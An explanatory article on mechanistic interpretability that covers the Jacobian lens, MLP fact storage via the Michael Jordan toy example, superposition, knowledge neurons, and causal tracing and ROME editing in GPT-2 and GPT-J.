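The unreadable first third is harder to interpret because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the lens may fail there. As a partial check, they fed the model blends of two country names and tracked the resulting states without the lens. In early layers, the state shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. Something seems to change at that depth, but this can't rule out earlier content in a form that the lens misses.

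### Swapping and removing words

The lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, so researchers can edit a state along those directions. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction the state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps made the corresponding new answer rank first 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

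The "spider" direction might have already contained some "8", which would make this result less interesting. To check, the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer at different depths. The middle-step swaps took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model uses the animal to get the number of legs.

In a related test close to the Polish example, researchers replaced "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

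Some of this is expected, because the lens picks out directions that affect the words a model produces. The researchers therefore built directions for the hidden steps without the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from restoring the concept along the lens directions.

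The researchers use the name "J-space" for the states that a few lens directions can combine to form. They compare it to a global workspace, a neuroscience term for a small store of information that many brain processes can use. The J-space is also small, with typically about 25 directions active at once, and these account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's states. The researchers take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

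Removing the J-space harmed some tasks much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers, sparing any word the model was already likely to output. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice exams and sentiment labelling barely changed, but translation and summarising got much worse. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions were disturbed far less than the answers to hidden-step questions. The Jacobian lens therefore can't show the whole process by which a model arrives at its next word.

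It can also show a word that the model isn't using for the task at hand. With a Spanish passage in the prompt, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. After a swap to "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in its language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a test with text of a fixed line width, the lens missed information that the model was using. The model broke its lines in about the right place although no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the number directions didn't move the breaks.

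Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens. Its poor results for number words may mean that the model represents small numbers in some other form. The main results are for Anthropic's closed models, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on them, although readings for some open models are available online.

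### What "the model's guess at layer 20" can mean

Taken literally, the phrase "running guess" at layer 20 describes a program that stops the forward pass after that layer, applies a lens and prints the top word. Researchers can build such a program, and its output would be a real guess. In an ordinary run, the model doesn't print that word, and it passes the whole vector to later layers. The phrase is acceptable as shorthand if the writer names the lens, because different lenses can give different words for the same state.

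The shorthand is more misleading at some depths than at others. Layer 20 is 83% of the way up GPT-2 Medium but 21% of the way up GPT-3. If GPT-3 resembled the Claude models, its layer 20 would fall in the part where the Jacobian lens produces almost nothing readable, and the tuned lens might well show "the". In the last few layers, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens largely agree, and "guess" comes close to its everyday meaning. In the middle layers, the top word may name the subject of the question, a step in a calculation or something the model will mention later. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

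The three stages in Lee and Trott's trace could be relabelled as follows. For the first 15 layers, the logit lens gives no sensible reading, which may be a limitation of the lens. At layers 16 to 19, the vector points most strongly towards "Poland", the country whose capital is the answer. From layer 20, it points towards "Warsaw", after several MLPs have probably helped turn it that way.

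## The Michael Jordan example of a fact stored in an MLP

In the Polish example, GPT-2's upper MLPs helped turn "Poland" into "Warsaw", but the experiments didn't show how two matrices of weights can store a fact about Poland. In the best-known explanation, 3Blue1Brown's lesson on MLPs, Sanderson and Sun build by hand the part of an MLP that would store the single fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

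### The construction in numbers

The construction uses three directions in the model's vector space: M for the first name Michael, J for the surname Jordan and B for basketball. For a vector E entering the MLP, the dot product M·E is 1 when E encodes the first name Michael and 0 or less otherwise. J·E works the same way for the surname Jordan.

Each neuron has a row in the MLP's first matrix, a constant called a bias, and a column in the second matrix. The lesson gives one neuron the row M + J and a bias of −1, so its output is

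n = ReLU((M + J)·E − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The neuron's column is B, so the MLP adds n times B to the residual stream.

| Name in the vector | M·E | J·E | Before ReLU | n | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

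The neuron acts as an AND gate because its output is positive only if both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. Without ReLU, the MLP would subtract basketball from the vector for Tim Duncan, who was also a basketball player.

Sanderson and Sun suggest that the column could include the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 as well as basketball, in which case the neuron would add everything the model associates with Jordan at once.

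### What the lesson takes for granted

The lesson states most of its assumptions openly:

- The model has directions for Michael, Jordan and basketball, and they are nearly perpendicular.
- An earlier attention step has already copied "Michael" into the vector for "Jordan", since the name takes two tokens.
- No dot product is greater than 1.
- The neuron uses ReLU, although many models use a smoother function called GELU.

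The choice of activation function matters least. GELU would change the four outputs in the table from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to about 0.84, 0, 0 and −0.16. The limit on dot products matters more. If the vector for Michael Phelps had a Michael value of 2, the neuron would calculate 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and the MLP would wrongly add basketball to his vector. Normalisation could cause the opposite error. If it halved both values for Michael Jordan, the neuron would calculate 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the MLP would add nothing.

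Near the end, Sanderson and Sun ask whether real models store facts like this. They maintain the geometric description, in which each row is a direction the neuron compares with the incoming vector and each column is what an active neuron adds. But they say individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan, and that how models store facts was not yet fully understood. They suggest superposition as a possible reason.

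### Six athletes in four neurons

If GPT-3 used one neuron per person, its 96 layers could represent 4.7 million people, with no neurons left for grammar or anything else. Superposition avoids this limit by letting many features share the same neurons.

The simplest way to share a neuron doesn't work. Suppose we want the Michael Jordan neuron to recognise Tim Duncan too, so we add his first and last names to the row. The neuron now outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because each of those combinations contains two of the four names in the row.

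Using several neurons per athlete solves most of this problem. In the extended toy example below, four neurons store the shirt numbers of six athletes, with a different pair of neurons for each athlete.

| Athlete | Shirt number | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 23 | 1 and 2 |
| Tim Duncan | 21 | 1 and 3 |
| Babe Ruth | 3 | 1 and 4 |
| George Brett | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Tom Brady | 12 | 2 and 4 |
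| Larry Bird | 33 | 3 and 4 |

Each neuron's row is the sum of the first names and surnames of its three athletes, with a bias of −1. Its column adds ½ to the score of each of their shirt numbers. Michael Jordan activates neurons 1 and 2, which each add ½ to the score for "23", for a total of 1. Neuron 1 also adds ½ to the scores for "21" and "3", and neuron 2 does the same for "5" and "12". This interference is smaller than the score for the right answer, and a later neuron with a bias of −½ could remove it. Michael Duncan activates only neuron 1, so no shirt number scores more than ½.

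The scheme fails when two athletes appear in the same vector. Michael Jordan and Larry Bird together activate all four neurons, and all six shirt numbers get a score of 1. In practice, a name usually has its own token positions, so a model rarely has to look up two people in one vector.

With more neurons, the interference can be much smaller. Suppose that an earlier layer has given each of 100,000 full names its own direction, and that each name activates a random 100 of the 49,152 neurons in one GPT-3 layer. Each of those neurons contributes a hundredth of the name's fact. Each neuron then responds to about 200 names, but any two names share only 100 × 100 / 49,152, or about 0.2, neurons on average. Looking up one name therefore brings in another name's fact at an average of 0.2% of full strength. Even the largest overlap with any other name would probably be only about four neurons, or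 4% of full strength.

### The faulty demonstration

A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit more if the angles between them may differ slightly from 90 degrees. To show how many more, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions in his video and nudged them apart until all the angles seemed to lie between 89 and 91 degrees.

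The text version of the lesson corrects this. The program barely penalised pairs of vectors that pointed in almost the same or opposite directions, and a few such pairs were hard to see at the edges of the plot. Sanderson now thinks the result he showed isn't possible in 100 dimensions.

A standard bound confirms this. For N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the average squared dot product over all pairs is at least

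(N/d − 1) / (N − 1)

With 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, this is 0.0099, or a typical deviation of 5.7 degrees from perpendicular. Random vectors are already about that close to perpendicular, so the program could improve very little on average. It could still produce a misleading plot, however. If the vectors collapsed into 100 perpendicular bundles of 100, 99% of pairs would be at exactly 90 degrees and the other 1% would be parallel.

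The general claim is still true, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. How many dimensions are needed for this to help depends on how far from perpendicular the directions can be. According to calculations by a viewer, Nick Yoder, which the lesson reproduces, allowing one degree of deviation isn't useful until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. With five degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for well over 40 billion directions.

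### 1,500 athletes in Pythia

The lesson refers to Google DeepMind research from December 2023 that used the same example. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out neuron by neuron how a real model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

Google DeepMind's researchers chose Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could name the right sport well for many athletes, and tested it on 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. According to their second post, they kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This excludes most lucky guesses, though perhaps not all.

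The overall process resembles the toy example. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token, and for two-token names the result is close to the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then add information about the person. By layer 6, a linear readout of the vector at that position gave the right sport for about 90% of athletes. The lookup also worked fairly well when the model received only the name, so it doesn't depend on a question about sport.

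The researchers then reduced the lookup to these five MLPs, which still gave the right sport 86% of the time. The remaining network was small enough for them to investigate what individual neurons were doing.

### Testing the AND gate

Google DeepMind's third post contains almost the same neuron as the lesson, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1). The researchers tested a less restrictive version of the idea, which they called single-step detokenization, and it failed three tests. In this version, a neuron can recognise several athletes and several neurons can recognise the same athlete, but every neuron still works directly from the parts of the name and adds all the facts about a person together.

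If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five MLPs wouldn't depend on one another's outputs. The researchers replaced what one MLP contributed to the input of another with an average value, and performance dropped significantly, especially when they replaced the output of MLP 2. This is weak evidence on its own, since MLP 2 might change every name in the same way and the later MLPs might depend only on that change.

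In Pythia, the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan generally weren't the ones that mattered for another. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew about him, including his sport, his team and his shirt number, and replaced the output of one neuron at a time with its average. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both are years. This counts against the idea that one column adds basketball, the Bulls and 23 together, because the same neurons should then matter for every fact about a person.

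The most direct test measured how much of the AND each neuron computes:

excess = n(Michael Jordan) − n(other first name, Jordan) − n(Michael, other surname) + n(neither name)

An AND gate has an excess of 1, and a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of 0. In the lesson's neuron, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 before ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the whole AND happens inside the neuron. In Pythia, for neurons that directly affected the predicted sport, the median share of the excess that arose inside the neuron was about 23%, because earlier layers had already mostly combined the names. The researchers warn that this experiment involved many subjective choices.

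### A baseball neuron, but no full account

Their other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", is that early MLPs scramble each name into a code almost perpendicular to every other name's code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer have similar representations. Later MLPs then match these codes to sports. This would avoid the Michael Duncan problem, because a neuron could respond to the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to mixtures of their names.

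The evidence for the hypothesis was mixed. As it predicts, the MLP outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing the simple additive structure of the names. But the MLPs produced larger outputs for known names, whereas pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names alike. A linear probe also recovered the sport better with each layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, rather than the information suddenly appearing at a lookup stage. The researchers concluded that the strict version of the hypothesis was false and that a looser version might be partly true but was very hard to test.

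One neuron in layer 5 was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. When a baseball player was compared with another athlete, the neuron was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with an average lowered the typical probability of the right answer for baseball players from about 85% to 75%, so the neuron contributes to the answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without it. The neuron represents a sport rather than a person, and it also responded to apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

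The third post describes the attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup as mostly a failure. The team suggested that there may be little to understand, because no general rule predicts a person's sport from their name. The model has to memorise each case, and nothing in training favoured an arrangement that people can read. The 1,500 facts were also too few to determine what each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five MLPs does. The team recommended treating these layers as a black box that turns a name into a useful vector, and studying how later layers use that vector.

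### Neurons that match patterns

Even if most neurons don't stand for a person, they may still respond to something recognisable. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They called each neuron's row a key and its column a value. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in total.

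For each neuron, the researchers searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and these patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings, depending on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly about surface features such as the last word. From layer 10 upwards, more of them were about the topic or meaning.

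These figures are easy to overinterpret. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which suggests that many neurons respond to several things. They also saw only the 25 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so most of the texts that activate a neuron may look quite different from those 25.

The columns were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each column to find the token it favoured most, then compared that token with the next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. Agreement was much higher for some neurons. One had a column that favoured "part", and that word came next in 92% of the 50 texts that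 activated the neuron most, as in "owing in large part".

Results also depended on neurons combining, since in at least 68% of cases the top token for a layer's whole MLP output was not the top token of any single neuron in that layer. Likewise, the MLP output in the six-athlete toy example can give "23" the highest score even though neither neuron alone scores it above two other numbers.

Lee and Trott retell this study but wrongly describe its model as a 16-layer version of GPT-2. Geva and colleagues used a model by Baevski and Auli, and OpenAI released GPT-2 with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The examples in the retelling are accurate, including a neuron in layer 13 for time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7". The statement that each neuron "matches a specific pattern" is too simple, since the study found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Lee and Trott also say that what a neuron adds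 can in many cases be thought of as a tentative prediction of the next word. That describes some neurons in the upper layers, but few in the lower ones.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made a claim much closer to the lesson's. They reported that a handful of "knowledge neurons" in BERT express each fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland.

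To find them, they gave BERT several differently worded sentences with the answer missing. For each neuron they calculated

score = w · ∫ (∂P(αw)/∂w) dα, for α from 0 to 1

where w is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The formula gradually turns the neuron up from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on P, so a high score means that the answer depends on that neuron. They kept neurons with high scores across most of the wordings, which was meant to exclude neurons that respond only to a particular phrasing.

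This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

This result doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so their method largely determined that number. With those neurons switched off, 71% of the original probability remained on average. The neurons help to express the fact, but the rest of the network must contain much of what produces it.

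Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words, but also of "scattered", which isn't a plural form but tends to appear before plural nouns.

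These shifts in probability usually did not change the answer. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed the answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, partly because a changed fact did not carry over to the reverse question even with a stronger editing method.

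Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A model could store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that changing one left the other intact, and many people would still say it had stored a fact. But the grammar results show that the search finds neurons that make certain words more likely, whatever the reason, so a high score is not enough to show that a neuron stores a fact.

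### Single neurons in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that individual neurons are somewhat easier to interpret than the Pythia results might imply. *Fact Finding* was written when sparse autoencoders, which look for features spread across many neurons, seemed much more promising than individual neurons. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that MLP neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features a sparse autoencoder learns. A neuron can be easy to interpret without storing a whole fact, as Pythia's baseball neuron shows.

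The strongest recent evidence for something like the lesson's neuron comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). This study looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to different prompts about the same person or thing. In all seven models tested, the candidates were mostly in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of these neurons erased the model's recall of facts about the matching entity but not about other entities. For most of the entities tested, activating the matching neuron was enough to recover correct facts even when the prompt didn't mention the entity.

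These neurons seem to recognise the person, which is one part of what the toy example describes. They need not store the facts themselves, because an early neuron could write "this is Michael Jordan" into the stream and later MLPs could add the sport, the team and the shirt number. This would also fit the Pythia result that different facts about Jordan depended on different neurons. However, the causal effects varied between model families, and the experiments used a selected set of entities. Some models may have such neurons for some well-known names but not for everyone.

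In one theoretical scheme for storing facts, an MLP has three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that such an MLP can recall all its facts perfectly, but it has to be large. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, it needs 3 × 1,500 × 3 = 13,500 neurons.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how much more efficient sharing can be. They measure the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. (In the six-athlete toy, the smallest margin for a known athlete is ½.) For an MLP that they construct by formula, with evenly spread names and answers, the smallest margin is at least

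1 − C·√(F·log F / (m·d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions in the stream and C a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact, and the rest is interference from all the others. Interference depends on m times d, so capacity grows roughly with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. Purely for scale, if C were 1, the margin for an MLP of GPT-3's size would stay positive up to about 35 million facts, compared with 49,152 at one neuron per fact.

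When Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer, the transformer could use them reliably only once the margin was well above zero, because attention delivers an imperfect version of the name. Their results show what an MLP can do, but not how closely trained language models follow the same scheme.

### An updated version of the toy

The lesson's account of rows that read and columns that write holds for real MLPs, with one amendment for newer models. Many of these use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two rows and multiplies the results, usually after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. In the simplest version, which Garcia and colleagues use for their construction, the Michael Jordan neuron would be

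n = (M·E) × (J·E)

This gives 1 × 1 = 1 for Michael Jordan, 1 × 0 = 0 for Michael Phelps and 0 × 0 = 0 for Tim Duncan, so the neuron computes AND without a bias or ReLU.

The rest of the toy example is less accurate. Pythia took several layers to recognise Michael Jordan, and it used largely different neurons for his sport, team and shirt number. It probably uses those neurons for many other names too. A model may have a single neuron that recognises him, as Qwen2.5-7B seems to for some entities, but many neurons would typically still each contribute a little to producing "basketball".

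## The claim that attention gathers context and MLPs hold knowledge

Lee and Trott pair the Warsaw example with one in which GPT-2 completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Attention heads copied that name from the prompt. "Warsaw" wasn't in the prompt, and GPT-2 produced it with the help of its feed-forward layers (MLPs). Lee and Trott generalise this contrast into a "division of labor" in which attention heads retrieve information from earlier words and feed-forward layers let the model remember information that isn't in the prompt. They suggest that the feed-forward layers can be thought of as a database of what the model learned in training.

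The 3Blue1Brown lessons teach a more cautious version. Sanderson and Sun say attention brings in context, and they call it "a common thought" that MLPs offer extra capacity to store facts.

The architecture guarantees the claim about attention, because information from elsewhere in the prompt can reach a prediction only through an attention head. The usual evidence that MLPs hold knowledge is their share of parameters, almost two-thirds in GPT-3. This is weaker support, because the attention matrices contain most of the rest and the design doesn't prevent them from storing facts too. Researchers have to intervene on a trained model to find out where it stores facts.

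### Causal tracing

Much of the later research builds on causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every state. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
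3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state at a chosen layer and position.

The effect of that state is

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the noisy run

A large effect means the state carries information the model can use to produce the answer, even though the rest of the subject is still damaged.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. As expected, restoring last-layer states at the end of the prompt also had large effects.

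The subject's last token is a sensible place to look up a fact because it is the first position where the whole name is available. "Need" could begin many things, so the vector can identify the Space Needle only at "le".

The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention had the larger effect.

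"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also restored a state at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their damaged values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer helped the model recover the answer, but restoring states from higher layers still did. Holding the attention outputs at their damaged values did not have a similar effect. The information in the low layers apparently has to pass through the middle MLPs before it can contribute to the answer.

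From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorised properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt. But tracing tests only hidden states, so it can show that the vector at "le" carries information about Seattle without showing which weights put it there.

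### Writing a false fact into one MLP

To test the weights, the researchers tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory. Each pattern of neuron outputs k is a key, and the vector W·k that the MLP adds to the stream is the value stored under it. To store a new value v under k, ROME sets

W_new = W + (v − W·k)·uᵀ / (uᵀ·k), where u = C⁻¹·k

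C is a matrix that summarises which neuron patterns occur together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For any other pattern k′, the output shifts by the fraction uᵀ·k′ / uᵀ·k of the change in the output for k.

A two-neuron example shows why this can be selective. If C is the identity and k is (1, 0), the pattern (0, 1) keeps its old value. The pattern (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, so it receives 60% of the change. In a real model, C helps limit how much the change disturbs patterns that are common in ordinary text.

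To make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes a key k by averaging the neuron outputs at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", with the name placed after each of 50 short random texts. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts, one at a time, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer:

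| Share of cases in GPT-2 XL | Unedited | Fine-tuned | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer beats the old one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Same, with the prompt reworded | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Similar subjects keep their old answer | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

The edits spread to related text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. But the edits didn't carry over to reverse statements, which need their own edits.

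ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and it handled reworded prompts best at layer 18. Tracing had found the strongest effects close to there, so the researchers took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

### Successful edits where the fact wasn't found

If an edit works because it reaches the stored fact, it should work best in the layers that tracing identifies for that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for each fact separately instead of comparing averages. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly.

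Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. Some appeared in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and scored the result as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, stronger tracing effects even went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13).

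One reason to discount the 94.8% is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left hardly any variation to explain within most layers. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

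Both papers can be right because layers add to a shared stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the 5 points for "Seattle" are still there. ROME searches for a vector v that has this effect, one strong enough to change the answer whatever the later layers contribute. Its success shows that layer 6 can influence the answer, but the old fact may have been stored elsewhere.

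Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Tracing finds where states carry the information in a forward pass, whereas editing finds where changing the weights can override it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, edits to the middle layers should succeed, but their success can't confirm where a particular fact was stored before the edit.

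Hase and colleagues were puzzled because, if layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, it should matter where a fact enters the stream. Experiments that shuffled the layers of Llama 2 make this less puzzling, since its middle layers turned out to share a common format and tolerate a good deal of reordering.

Tracing was more useful for choosing the token position. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. The two papers undermine the idea that each fact has an address, as a record in a database does. Overwriting the wrong record in a database doesn't change the result of a query for the right one, but an edit in the "wrong" layer of GPT-J usually changes the answer.

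### Following one fact to the answer

Neither experiment explains how a property added at the subject's position becomes the next word several tokens later. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continued with "Apple". They found that the process has three stages.

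In the first, the early MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token. The researchers applied the logit lens to this vector and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. By the upper layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". The model does this before it reaches the question, so it can't yet select the property the question will require. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

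Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. To find out when, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a range of layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. This drop occurred at earlier layers than the largest drop from blocking the subject.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the answer from the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject in those layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one layer's attention output, read with the unembedding, ranked the final answer first. At least one layer's MLP output did so in 31.3%. Both can therefore supply the answer at the last position, as the Warsaw example also suggests.

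This extraction is more than copying. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector just before attention brought it to the top. A head's value and output matrices together form a linear map, like the matrix that ROME edits, so a head too could read a vector for Beats Music and write "Apple".

Geva and colleagues looked for such mappings in the weights. They passed the embedding of each subject token through a head's matrices and then through the unembedding, and checked whether the answer was among the top ten tokens. They found a head with the right mapping for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the mappings were spread over 150 heads, and the heads that came up most often each held hundreds of mappings.

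The test is approximate, because in a real forward pass a head's input is the enriched vector rather than a bare embedding. Much of the study also relies on the logit lens, which can be inaccurate in early layers. But the blocking experiments show, without the lens, that information from the subject reaches the last position late. Successful extractions fell by up to half when the researchers gave the upper attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, from before the MLPs had made most of their changes to it, so the 68.2% doesn't mean that attention stores that share of the facts.

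### Several partial answers

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a less selective process than the one the three-stage account could suggest, in which a single head uses the question to fetch exactly the right fact. The paper mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete experiments, and measured how much each component directly added to the scores of right and wrong answers.

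"Summing Up the Facts" distinguishes four contributions to the model's answer for the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", all at the last position. Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote associated words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read from "country" and promote many countries. Mixed heads read from both. The MLPs also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

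The following scores are invented, but they show how the contributions can give the right answer when most of them can't do so alone:

| Contribution | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLPs at the last position | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The subject heads promote the country and the city about equally, the relation heads promote different countries about equally, and the MLPs promote the wrong country more than the right one. The model outputs "Italy" because it is the only word that all four promote.

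Some subject heads produce the same output whatever the prompt asks. One of them promoted "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Similarly, the relation heads' outputs didn't depend on the subject. Replacing the outputs of the strongest relation heads with their outputs from other prompts didn't reduce performance on average, although preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

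These results also bear on how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next in the Mary example, which Lee and Trott leave open. In factual prompts, relation heads and MLPs appear to do the corresponding job by promoting the right kind of word. Chughtai and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies tended to miss this because they compared only candidates of the right kind, such as "Mary" and "John".

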